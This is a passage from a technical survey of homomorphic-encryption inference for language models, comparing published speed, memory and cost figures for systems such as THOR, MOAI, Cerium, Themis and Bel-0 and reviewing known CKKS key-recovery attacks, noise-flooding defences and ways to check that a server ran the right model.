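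Perplexity is a better test for generators, though it has a similar gap. It measures how well the model predicts each token of an existing text from the tokens before it, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. It is also an average, which can hide a rare but complete failure. Such failures are more likely in longer texts. If one 128-token passage in 1,000 pushed a value out of range, and passages failed independently, about 3% of 4,096-token texts would contain such a passage.

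The owner of a generative model should therefore run the exact and polynomial versions without encryption and have both write long answers to the same prompts, always choosing the most likely token. The owner should measure where the two texts first differ, how well each answer does its task, and how often a value leaves its approximation interval. Few of these answers can be repeated under encryption because encrypted runs are slow. Park and colleagues estimate 33 seconds per output token for Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090s, so a 500-token answer would take about 4.6 hours. The best prompts to repeat are those that came closest to pushing a value out of its interval in the unencrypted runs.

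## Measuring speed, memory and cost

In January 2026, Park and colleagues reported 33 seconds per output token for an encrypted Llama. Their March slides list 1 second per token, and in November a public service generated 1.7 tokens per second. Much of this speedup is real progress, but published times also differ in what they include.

### What a published time counts

A 2026 experiment with Llama-3 and the Concrete ML library reached up to 80 tokens per second on an Intel i9 desktop processor. That is 47 times the speed of the November service, which uses eight data-centre graphics processors. The experiment was faster because it ran only some of the model's layers on encrypted data, and the rest ran on unencrypted data at normal speed.

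The average time per text in a batch can be much shorter than the wait for an answer. MOAI's 141 seconds per text is the total time for 256 texts divided by 256, so the batch takes ten hours and no answer is ready until it finishes. Fan and colleagues list this figure as a latency next to THOR's 602 seconds, the time for a single text. They warn readers not to compare the rows directly because the models, the hardware and what the timings include all differ, but they don't mention that MOAI's figure is averaged over a batch.

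Some whole-model times are extrapolated from a single layer. Park and colleagues timed the second block of Llama-2-7B on eight RTX 4090s and multiplied by 32, which gave 85 seconds for the prompt and 33 for each later token. Fan and colleagues timed both a single layer and the whole model, so their results show how far off such estimates can be. In Themis, layer 16 took 11.12 seconds, which predicts 356 seconds for 32 layers, 3% less than the measured 366. With THOR's packing, the same layer took 60.87 seconds, which predicts 1,948 seconds, 18% more than the measured 1,652.

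Papers may also report projections for a large model next to measurements on small ones. Chen and colleagues give a 9.9-fold speedup for Bifrost on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, but this compares projected times. Their direct encrypted runs used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and Qwen3 with 600 million. Speedups also depend on the baseline. *EncryptedLLM* (2025) reports running GPT-2 over 200 times faster than its baseline, but a user can't work out the waiting time from that ratio alone.

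Fan and colleagues' figure of 366 seconds excludes the time the client spends splitting the prompt into tokens, looking up their embeddings and encrypting them. This matters little because a 128-token prompt fills only 16 ciphertexts. Leaving out the transfer of evaluation keys can matter much more, as the section on memory below explains.

The strength of the encryption also affects speed. Fan and colleagues use a ring degree of 65,536 and a modulus made of one 60-bit prime and a chain of 59-bit primes with a depth of 37. The modulus is about 2,200 bits long, even without the auxiliary modulus for key switching, which is well over the 1,747-bit limit for 128-bit security at this ring degree. If the published parameters are correct, Themis offers less than 128-bit security, probably below 100 bits. Doubling the ring degree would fix this but make every operation slower.

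### BERT-base with 128 tokens

*A Scalable Multi-GPU Framework for Encrypted Large-Model Inference* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents Cerium, a system that divides encrypted computation among several Nvidia GPUs. Its reported time for BERT-base is 8 seconds, the shortest in the table.

| System | Published time per text | Hardware | Texts processed together | Time until an answer is ready |
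|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | 37.3 s | Graphics processors | 32 or more | At least 20 minutes |
| THOR | 602 s | One A100 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| MOAI | 141 s | One H200 | 256 | 10 hours |
| Terrazzo | 7.0 s | One RTX 5090 | 256 | 30 minutes |
| Cerium | 8 s | Nvidia processors, probably several | Probably 1 | 8 seconds |

The published time for NEXUS is hard to reconcile with the LEAF team's test, in which NEXUS's feed-forward block alone took 5,378 seconds per batch, or 168 per text. The per-text time is 4.5 times the published time for the whole model. If the 5,378 seconds cover only one of the 12 blocks, the feed-forward layers alone would take 54 times the published time. Slower hardware in the LEAF test could explain much of the gap, but the published time also leaves out the conversions between packing formats, so it is best read as a lower bound.

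Part of MOAI's lead over THOR comes from hardware. On an A100, which THOR used, MOAI takes 284 seconds per text instead of 141. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists hourly rental prices from October 2026 of $1.38 for an A100 with the faster connector, $2.73 for an H100 and $3.62 for an H200. At these prices, the processor time for one text costs 23 cents with THOR and 14 cents with MOAI. THOR takes 4.3 times as long per text but costs only 1.6 times as much. MOAI's figures assume a full batch, and a single text would cost the same $36 as the whole batch.

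Cerium's time of eight seconds is 75 times shorter than THOR's, but Cerium probably used several processors and THOR only one. If Cerium used eight, as it did for Llama, it took 64 processor-seconds to process the text, about a ninth of THOR's total. Newer processors would still account for some of that reduction.

Unencrypted BERT-base takes 4.5 milliseconds on an A100. THOR took about 134,000 times as long, also on an A100, and even Cerium is much slower than the unencrypted model.

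The public FHE benchmark suite has a BERT workload, which gives every entrant the same task and should make results easier to compare. They would still depend on the hardware, the security level and whether the reported time is for one text or an average over many. A company's claim to lead a benchmark is therefore of little use without the score and these details.

### Llama with 7 to 8 billion parameters

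For text generators, the time to the first token and the time for each later token are separate measurements. The time to the first token covers processing the whole prompt. Later tokens come one at a time, and the server reuses the encrypted keys and values from earlier tokens.

| System | Encrypted prompt tokens | Hardware | First token | Each later token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | 8 | Four A100s | 415 s | | Average of 51.84 s per prompt token |
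| MOAI | 8 | One A100 | 225 s | | Sum of separate measurements |
| Cerium | 128 | Eight H100s | 295 s | | Published run time |
| Cerium | 128 | Eight B200s | 134 s | | Published run time |
| CryptoLab, January 2026 | 128, after up to 3,968 public ones | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s | 33 s | One block times 32 |
| CryptoLab, March 2026 | 128 | Eight RTX 5090s | 15 s | 1 s | Slides |
| Themis | 128 | One H100 | 366 s | | Full run, without client steps |
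| Bel-0, November 2026 | Up to 128 | Eight B200s | Under 5 s | 0.6 s | Company's figures for a public service |

Eight tokens are about six English words, so the eight-token results do not show how the same systems would handle a normal prompt. Some of the work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the number of attention scores grows with its square.

Cerium finishes sooner than Themis but uses more than six times as much processor time, taking 2,360 processor-seconds across eight H100s while Themis runs on one. At Mills's prices, the first token costs $1.79 in processor time with Cerium and $0.28 with Themis. Cerium has the extra work of coordinating several processors, and Themis saves a great deal by reusing encoded weights. Themis's long modulus probably helps too, because it leaves more levels between bootstraps, so part of its advantage may come from weaker encryption.

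Adding processors shortens the prompt stage much more than the generation stage. When Park and colleagues went from four RTX 4090s to eight, the time for one Llama-2-7B block fell by 41% for the prompt but only 13% for a later token, from 1.18 to 1.03 seconds. During generation, the server handles a single token's 4,096 numbers, so there is little to divide, and Park and colleagues split only the matrix products among the processors.

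Generation is also inefficient because it processes so little data at a time. The January estimates were an average of 0.66 seconds per prompt token and 33 seconds per generated token, 50 times as long. One token's 4,096 numbers leave most of a ciphertext's 65,536 slots empty, but bootstrapping a nearly empty ciphertext in the usual way takes about as long as bootstrapping a full one.

In their slides from March, Park and colleagues report 15 seconds to the first token and 1 second for each later one, which makes the prompt stage 5.7 times faster than before and generation 33 times faster. New hardware can't account for all of the speedup, because memory speed limits most CKKS operations and an RTX 5090 reads its memory only about 1.8 times as fast as an RTX 4090. Park and colleagues don't explain the rest, or say whether they timed full runs or multiplied the time for one block by 32. They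 do compare the 15 seconds with Cerium's 134 seconds on eight much more expensive processors.

### Bel-0

Belfort, which grew out of a cryptography group at KU Leuven, opened Bel-0 to the public on November 30, 2026. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200s. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) reports that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and then writes about two tokens per second. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact speed of 1.7 tokens per second.

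De Poorter calls this more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. The claim is roughly right against some earlier results but not against CryptoLab's slides:

| Earlier result | Bel-0's advantage, first token | Bel-0's advantage, later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cerium on eight B200s | At least 27 times | |
| CryptoLab, January | At least 17 times | 56 times |
| CryptoLab, March | At least 3 times | 1.7 times |

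The comparison with Cerium is the most direct because both systems ran on eight B200s, but it measures time to first token, while De Poorter's figure of 20 refers to tokens per second. The March slides come from a company working with Seoul National University, so Belfort may not have counted them as academic, but they show that Bel-0 was not far ahead of everyone else in generating text. A B200 also reads memory more than four times as fast as an RTX 5090, so CryptoLab may be using its hardware more efficiently.

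Bel-0 probably chooses the next token under encryption, a step that CryptoLab's January figures leave out. According to Belfort, a request adds about 0.5 megabytes of network traffic, and streaming a 100-token answer raises the total to about 1.4 megabytes, which leaves about 9 kilobytes per answer token. Llama 3.1 scores 128,256 possible next tokens, and 9 kilobytes could hold only about half a bit per score, so the server can't be sending the client all the scores.

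Bel-0 accepts prompts of at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together can have at most 513. The longest answer to a full prompt is therefore 385 tokens and takes just under four minutes. Bel-0 keeps no history, so a follow-up question starts a new conversation. Belfort fixed the length to keep the prompt and the stored keys and values compact. A longer limit would require splitting this data across several ciphertexts, adapting attention to work across them, and retuning the precision of the encrypted functions.

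Belfort recommends Bel-0 for batch work such as classifying documents or summarising records overnight. It is fast enough for this, but a 128-token prompt holds only about 100 English words, including the instructions, so each document has to be very short. Bel-0 serves one request at a time, and each record would take about 16 seconds with a 20-token answer, so it could process roughly 1,800 records in an eight-hour night.

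### Memory and evaluation keys

Themis needs at most 58.9 gibibytes of memory, which fits on one H100 because it encodes the weights only as it needs them.

Evaluation keys also take up this memory. With Themis's parameters, one key takes up about 240 megabytes, because it consists of ten polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients stored modulo about 46 primes. The keys for a hundred rotation distances would take up 24 gigabytes. A server can use fewer keys by building long rotations from short ones, but each extra rotation takes time.

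Bel-0's evaluation keys take up about 45 gigabytes for each secret key. The preview stores only one set because all its users share one secret key. When every user has a separate secret key, each will have to upload a set once. The upload takes an hour at 100 megabits per second and uses about 32,000 times as much traffic as a 100-token answer.

The size of the keys also affects how many people can share a processor. Ordinary services use one copy of the model for many users, and Belfort estimates that several Bel-0 users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar. But each user's full key set takes up 45 gigabytes, so four sets would fill 180 of the B200's 192 gigabytes of memory, leaving almost no room for anything else. The server could keep the keys in its ordinary memory, but copying one user's set to the processor takes most of a second. Spreading the keys over several processors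 would help, as would giving a whole organisation one key, which Belfort is considering.

### Encrypted and ordinary inference on the same hardware

The speed of unencrypted text generation for one user depends mainly on how fast the processor reads the weights. Llama 3.1 8B has about 16 gigabytes of weights in half precision, and a B200 reads about 8 terabytes per second, so one processor could generate up to about 500 tokens per second. Bel-0 generates 1.7 tokens per second on eight processors. Per processor, the unencrypted model is more than 2,000 times as fast, before counting the gain from serving many users at once.

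An operator would normally use eight B200s to run a much larger model. In aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), the Belgian research institute imec reports running GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, on eight B200s at a total of 170 tokens per second for 16 users, a hundred times Bel-0's rate. GLM-5.2 also solved 62.5% of imec's coding tasks, the same share as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Belfort says that Llama 3.1 8B falls far short of frontier models, so Belfort's users give up capability as well as speed.

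GLM-5.2 and Bel-0 run on the same hardware, so their costs per token also differ a hundredfold. Assuming B200s cost at least as much to rent as H200s, eight of them cost at least $29 an hour. At that price, a dollar buys about 21,000 tokens from GLM-5.2 and about 210 from Bel-0. Belfort's estimate of 2,800 tokens per dollar on shared processors would close much of the gap, though Bel-0 would still be a far weaker model. These figures assume the machines are always busy. Idle time raises the cost per token, and it affects a small private service more than a large shared one.

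Engineering time adds to the cost and is harder to measure. The Llama systems depend on packings and level budgets that experts designed around one model family. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, describes Google's tool that automatically converts programs to run on encrypted data. Google demonstrated it in August 2026 on four pre-trained models, which Kun calls "small, but nontrivial".

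### Custom chips

Chips designed for HE can keep large ciphertexts and keys close to the arithmetic units, so they spend less time waiting for memory. Most of the high speeds published for such chips, including those for CraterLake (2022), come from simulation. Designers write a detailed model of the chip and calculate how long each operation would take, without manufacturing it.

Jayashankar and colleagues say that Cerium matches CraterLake's performance. This comparison favours ordinary graphics processors more than it first appears to, because Cerium's times come from hardware that anyone can rent. Cerium also bootstraps in 7.5 milliseconds, which its team says makes it the first graphics-processor system to take less than 10. Bootstrap times are only comparable if the number of slots, the precision and the number of levels left afterwards are the same.

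Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025) describes an accelerator that Belfort already sells through Amazon's cloud marketplace, for uses such as fraud detection and genomic analysis. Belfort nevertheless chose Nvidia processors for Bel-0, so the accelerator's ability to speed up smaller encrypted computations is not evidence that custom hardware can run a language model faster.

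In a September 2025 press release, *Cornami and DESILO Bring Encrypted AI to Scale with Deployable FHE-Based LLM*, the chip company Cornami promised encrypted inference at "near plaintext speeds". It argues that products with known weights make up over 90% of a language model's computation and that its method performs them with extremely low overhead. That share is plausible for an unencrypted model, but encryption slows the other operations down much more. In Themis, the products with known weights, together with SiLU, take 5.65 of the 11.12 seconds for one layer. If a chip did all of that work instantly, the layer would still take 5.47 seconds, so the model would be only about twice as fast. To come near plaintext speed, a chip also has to speed up bootstrapping, softmax and the products of encrypted matrices.

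Belfort plans to release Bel-1, a model designed for encrypted computing, in 2027. It plans to follow this with dedicated hardware and aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029. The planned models have 27 and 70 billion parameters, so the hardware would have to offset a three- to ninefold increase in weights as well as the current hundredfold gap in cost per token.

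## Checking what the encryption protects

Encrypted inference is worth its overhead only if it keeps the prompt private, and whether it does depends on what the server might do. Almost all papers on encrypted Transformers assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which runs the agreed computation correctly but may study everything it receives to learn the prompt.

### What the server can see

In Fan and colleagues' Themis, the server holds the encrypted prompt, the evaluation keys and every intermediate ciphertext. As long as the ring-LWE problem is hard, the server can't use these to learn anything about the prompt, the values computed from it or the answer. The sequence length, the encryption parameters and the run time are public. The run time reveals little, because the server performs the same operations whatever the encrypted numbers are. Fan and colleagues do not cover side channels,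 which leak information indirectly through signals such as power use, or servers that break the protocol.

Belfort points out that its server also sees each request's arrival time, size and network address. A client can hide the length of a prompt by padding it, but the length of the answer is harder to hide. The server can't read the token that marks the end of an answer, so either it must generate up to a fixed limit or the client must tell it when to stop, which reveals the length. On Bel-0, always generating up to the limit would take nearly four minutes per answer.

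The user also has to trust the client software, which reads the prompt before encryption and holds the key. Bel-0's client is a web page from Belfort, which also runs the server. A dishonest provider could change the page's code to send itself the prompt. An installed program that outsiders can inspect would reduce this risk.

### How a decrypted result can reveal the key

CKKS has a weakness that exact schemes mostly avoid. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) showed that anyone who has a ciphertext and its decrypted result can usually calculate the secret key.

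Decrypting a CKKS ciphertext gives b + a·s = m + e, which still contains the encryption error e. An exact scheme rounds this error away. An attacker who knows m + e can subtract b to get a·s and, since a is public, solve for s with ordinary algebra.

For example, suppose numbers wrap around at 100, the key s is 3, the message is 7, the error is 1 and a is 11. Then b is 7 + 1 − 33 = −25, which wraps around to 75. The client decrypts 75 + 33 = 108, which wraps around to 8. If the client shares the 8, it reveals the message plus the error that makes the encryption secure. The server can then compute 8 − 75 = −67, which wraps around to 33, and solve 11·s = 33 to get the key, 3. If the server knew only the exact message, 7, it would get 32 instead of 33, and the wrong key, 12.

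Li and Micciancio tested the attack on four CKKS libraries (HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib), using parameters with well over 256 bits of security. In most settings it recovered the key in all 100 runs. The failures occurred in settings with very large encoded numbers, where floating-point rounding made the result less precise. Longer computations didn't stop the attack. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, mostly spent generating keys and running the encrypted computation.

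The server can carry out this attack without cheating or knowing the prompt, but it needs the decrypted numbers, so a client that keeps them private is safe from it. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes a case where the decrypted result is meant to be shared. Several organisations encrypt data under a common key and receive a decrypted model trained on all of it. Any of them could then recover the key and read the others' data.

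Exact schemes can also be vulnerable. Pelissier's *New Key-Recovery Attacks Against FHE* explains two attacks from 2024 on BFV, BGV and TFHE. They exploit errors that grow large enough to change the decrypted message, so a wrong result reveals something about the error. One would take more than 300 years against the default parameters of the TFHE-rs library.

### Adding noise before sharing a result

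The usual remedy is noise flooding, in which the client adds enough random noise to a decrypted result to hide the original error. Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, proved that this works for CKKS and that much less noise would not be enough. They estimate that standard 128-bit security takes about 75 bits of noise, or about 45 bits if the designer accepts a chance of about 1 in 2⁶⁴ that the noise fails to hide the error.

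Each extra bit of noise removes a bit of precision. According to a forum reply in *In CKKS, does OpenFHE always add the noise before decoding?*, OpenFHE's flooding mode adds noise about 30 bits above the existing error. An encrypted Transformer accurate to 12 bits would then have no accurate bits left. To return 12 accurate bits, it would have to compute to about 42, but the two sample bootstraps in the section on encryption parameters reach only 12 and 16. By default, OpenFHE adds only a little noise, to protect against accidental sharing.

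Deciding how much error the noise has to cover is also hard. *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on OpenFHE's flooding mode, which estimated the error for an average case. An attacker who chooses the inputs and the computation can make the error much larger than that estimate. For example, adding up 1,000 independent ciphertexts increases the typical error about 32 times, while adding up 1,000 copies of one ciphertext increases it 1,000 times. Guo and colleagues recovered the key from a single shared result.

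Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) replied that the attack misuses the library, because it estimates the noise for one computation and then runs another. They recommend fixing the computation first and then choosing parameters for it. This suits a Transformer, which performs the same operations for every prompt. However, a prompt that pushes a value outside its polynomial's interval could still produce an error far above the estimate.

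Researchers have since tried to make the remedy less costly:

- Ogilvie (2025), in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, proves that losing as little as two more bits can protect the key when most of the error comes from rescaling. In a Transformer, bootstrapping may contribute more error than rescaling, so two bits might not be enough.
- *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) gives a computer-checked security proof with a tighter bound over repeated decryptions, which allows less noise.
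- Bossuat, Costache and colleagues studied rounding off the digits that the error has touched. An abstract on Meetup for a talk about this work describes the loss in efficiency as modest.

Measuring the actual error in each ciphertext and adding noise to match has not worked. The measurement uses the secret key, so the amount of noise carries information. Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026), in *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes*, recovered the full key from OpenFHE's version of this method within hours on an ordinary laptop.

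### Which Transformer protocols share decrypted values

None of the main protocol types has to send decrypted numbers back to the server, though some make a mistake easier:

| Protocol | What the client sends after decrypting | What could expose the key |
|---|---|---|
| One encrypted run (THOR, MOAI, Themis) | Nothing | Sharing the raw results |
| Server picks tokens under encryption (Rho and colleagues, Bel-0) | Nothing | Sharing the raw token vectors |
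| Client picks each token | The next token, encrypted again | Sending the scores back unencrypted |
| Client computes nonlinear functions (THE-X) | Function values, encrypted again | Returning values unencrypted |
| HE combined with MPC (BOLT, BLB) | Encrypted shares and masked values | A faulty mask |

Re-encrypting a value protects it because a fresh ciphertext hides both the value and the old error. A client that picks each next token can therefore look up the token's embedding, encrypt it and send it without exposing the key. If the client sent the token unencrypted to save computation, the server could read the answer as it was generated.

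Rho and colleagues avoid the exchange by sampling under encryption, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* that Bel-0 does too. The client still has to decrypt the result to read it, and the user may then paste the text into an email or a public document. Sharing the text is much safer than sharing the decrypted numbers, because picking the largest entry in each vector discards almost all the noise. However, an assistant that searches the web using its answer would reveal part of the content.

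### What a dishonest server could learn

A server that breaks the protocol can learn the key without seeing any decrypted numbers. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only whether the client accepted each result.

The attack starts from the public encryption key, which is itself an encryption of zero. Adding a constant t to the key's component a changes what it decrypts to from e to e + t·s, which gives the server an encryption of the secret key multiplied by t. The server then uses the rotation keys it needs for bootstrapping to move the secret key's coefficients into slots. From these it builds a ciphertext that decrypts to a normal-looking value if a guess about one coefficient is right, and to an unacceptable value if the guess is wrong. If the server then sees an error message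 or an automatic retry, it can infer that the guess was wrong.

At a ring degree of 65,536, recovering an ordinary key took about 109,000 such answers, and the attack succeeded every time. A sparse key with 128 non-zero coefficients took about 1,800. If a client sent 100 requests a day, the attack would take about three years for the ordinary key and 18 days for the sparse one. Sparse keys are therefore weaker against this attack, as they are against the lattice attacks published in 2026.

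Bian and colleagues randomise each ciphertext so that the queries look unrelated, and they can hide the queries inside honest results. A client would still see an unusual number of failed answers. It should therefore avoid automatic retries that the server can observe, and replace its key after repeated failures. For Bel-0, a new key would mean uploading another 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys.

### Checking that the server ran the right model

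Encryption doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from the model the user asked for. As Belfort acknowledges, the server could run a different model and return the result as a valid ciphertext. It could use a smaller model to save money, or ignore the prompt and encrypt a text written in advance. Belfort notes that conventional cloud AI services don't prove that they computed the answer correctly either. But their operators, or an auditor with access to their logs, can compare a prompt with its answer, which nobody without the key can do when both are encrypted.

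Cryptographic proof systems let a client check that a computation was correct without repeating it. No published system appears to do this for a whole encrypted language model, so the overhead has not been measured. It would be high, because creating a proof usually takes orders of magnitude longer than running the computation, and the server would have to prove the encrypted computation, which is already slow. If proving took 1,000 times as long as running, Themis's 366 seconds for one prompt would become more than four days.

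The client can check the server with less computation by mixing in test prompts with known answers. The server can't tell these from real prompts, so the client would soon catch a server that always used the wrong model. If the server cheated on only 1% of requests, the client would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of catching it, and each test takes as much computation as a real request. The check works best when the server always picks the most likely token, because the correct answer is then predictable.

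Attestation from trusted hardware could also show which program the server ran. The user would then depend on the chip maker for the correctness of the answer, but not for the privacy of the prompt.

### Protecting the model's weights

The server usually holds the weights unencrypted, which doesn't matter if the model is public, like Llama, or if the model's owner runs the server. But if a bank fine-tuned a model on its own records and ran it on a rented cloud server, it would expose those weights to the cloud company.

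Encrypting the weights too would turn every product with unencrypted weights into a product of two encrypted matrices, which took about 37 times as long per scalar multiplication in Fan and colleagues' THOR-style test. Anyone with the secret key could also decrypt the weights, so encrypting them makes sense mainly when the same organisation owns and uses the model.

The weights also need protection from the client, who holds the decryption key. CKKS doesn't automatically hide the server's computation from the client, because the error in the decrypted result depends on the numbers the server multiplied by. The server can add its own noise before returning the result, but this again reduces precision.

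The scores themselves reveal more about the weights. Llama-3-8B computes its 128,256 scores for the next token from only 4,096 hidden numbers, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of the output matrix. A client that collected slightly more than 4,096 lists, which eleven answers of 385 tokens would supply, could work out that matrix up to an unknown mixing of its columns. CKKS errors would make the result slightly less accurate. The client couldn't recover the earlier layers this way, but it could train an imitation of the model on the full lists of scores, which are much more informative than single tokens. A client that computes the nonlinear functions, as in THE-X, learns far more about the weights.

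Selecting the token under encryption, as NEXUS does, hides the scores from the client. Limiting the number of requests also helps, and the provider can do this without reading any prompts.

### Keys in the Bel-0 preview

The Bel-0 preview doesn't keep its users' prompts private. All users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed, the number from which software can regenerate that key. Belfort says that anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the preview can decrypt it, and that the preview is suitable only for test data. On its chat page, Belfort also tells users not to submit real sensitive data, although it invites them to try "a sensitive question" about topics such as lab results.

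De Poorter writes in his announcement that "only the user holds the key to read the answer" and that neither Belfort nor the cloud provider can see the data. This describes the planned service, not the public preview, in which Belfort has both the ciphertexts and the key.

The shared key is a shortcut that spares Belfort from storing 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for every user of the demonstration, and not a flaw in homomorphic encryption. The server does the same arithmetic whichever key the client uses, so the preview's speed and answer quality should carry over to private keys. Belfort says testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, and it plans to have each user or organisation generate a key on its own device in future releases.

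Private keys bring practical problems that the preview doesn't test. Someone who steals a key can read every old ciphertext kept on the server, so users should replace their keys from time to time. If a whole organisation shared one key, any employee with the key who obtained a colleague's ciphertexts could read their prompts, and a stolen laptop could expose the whole organisation.
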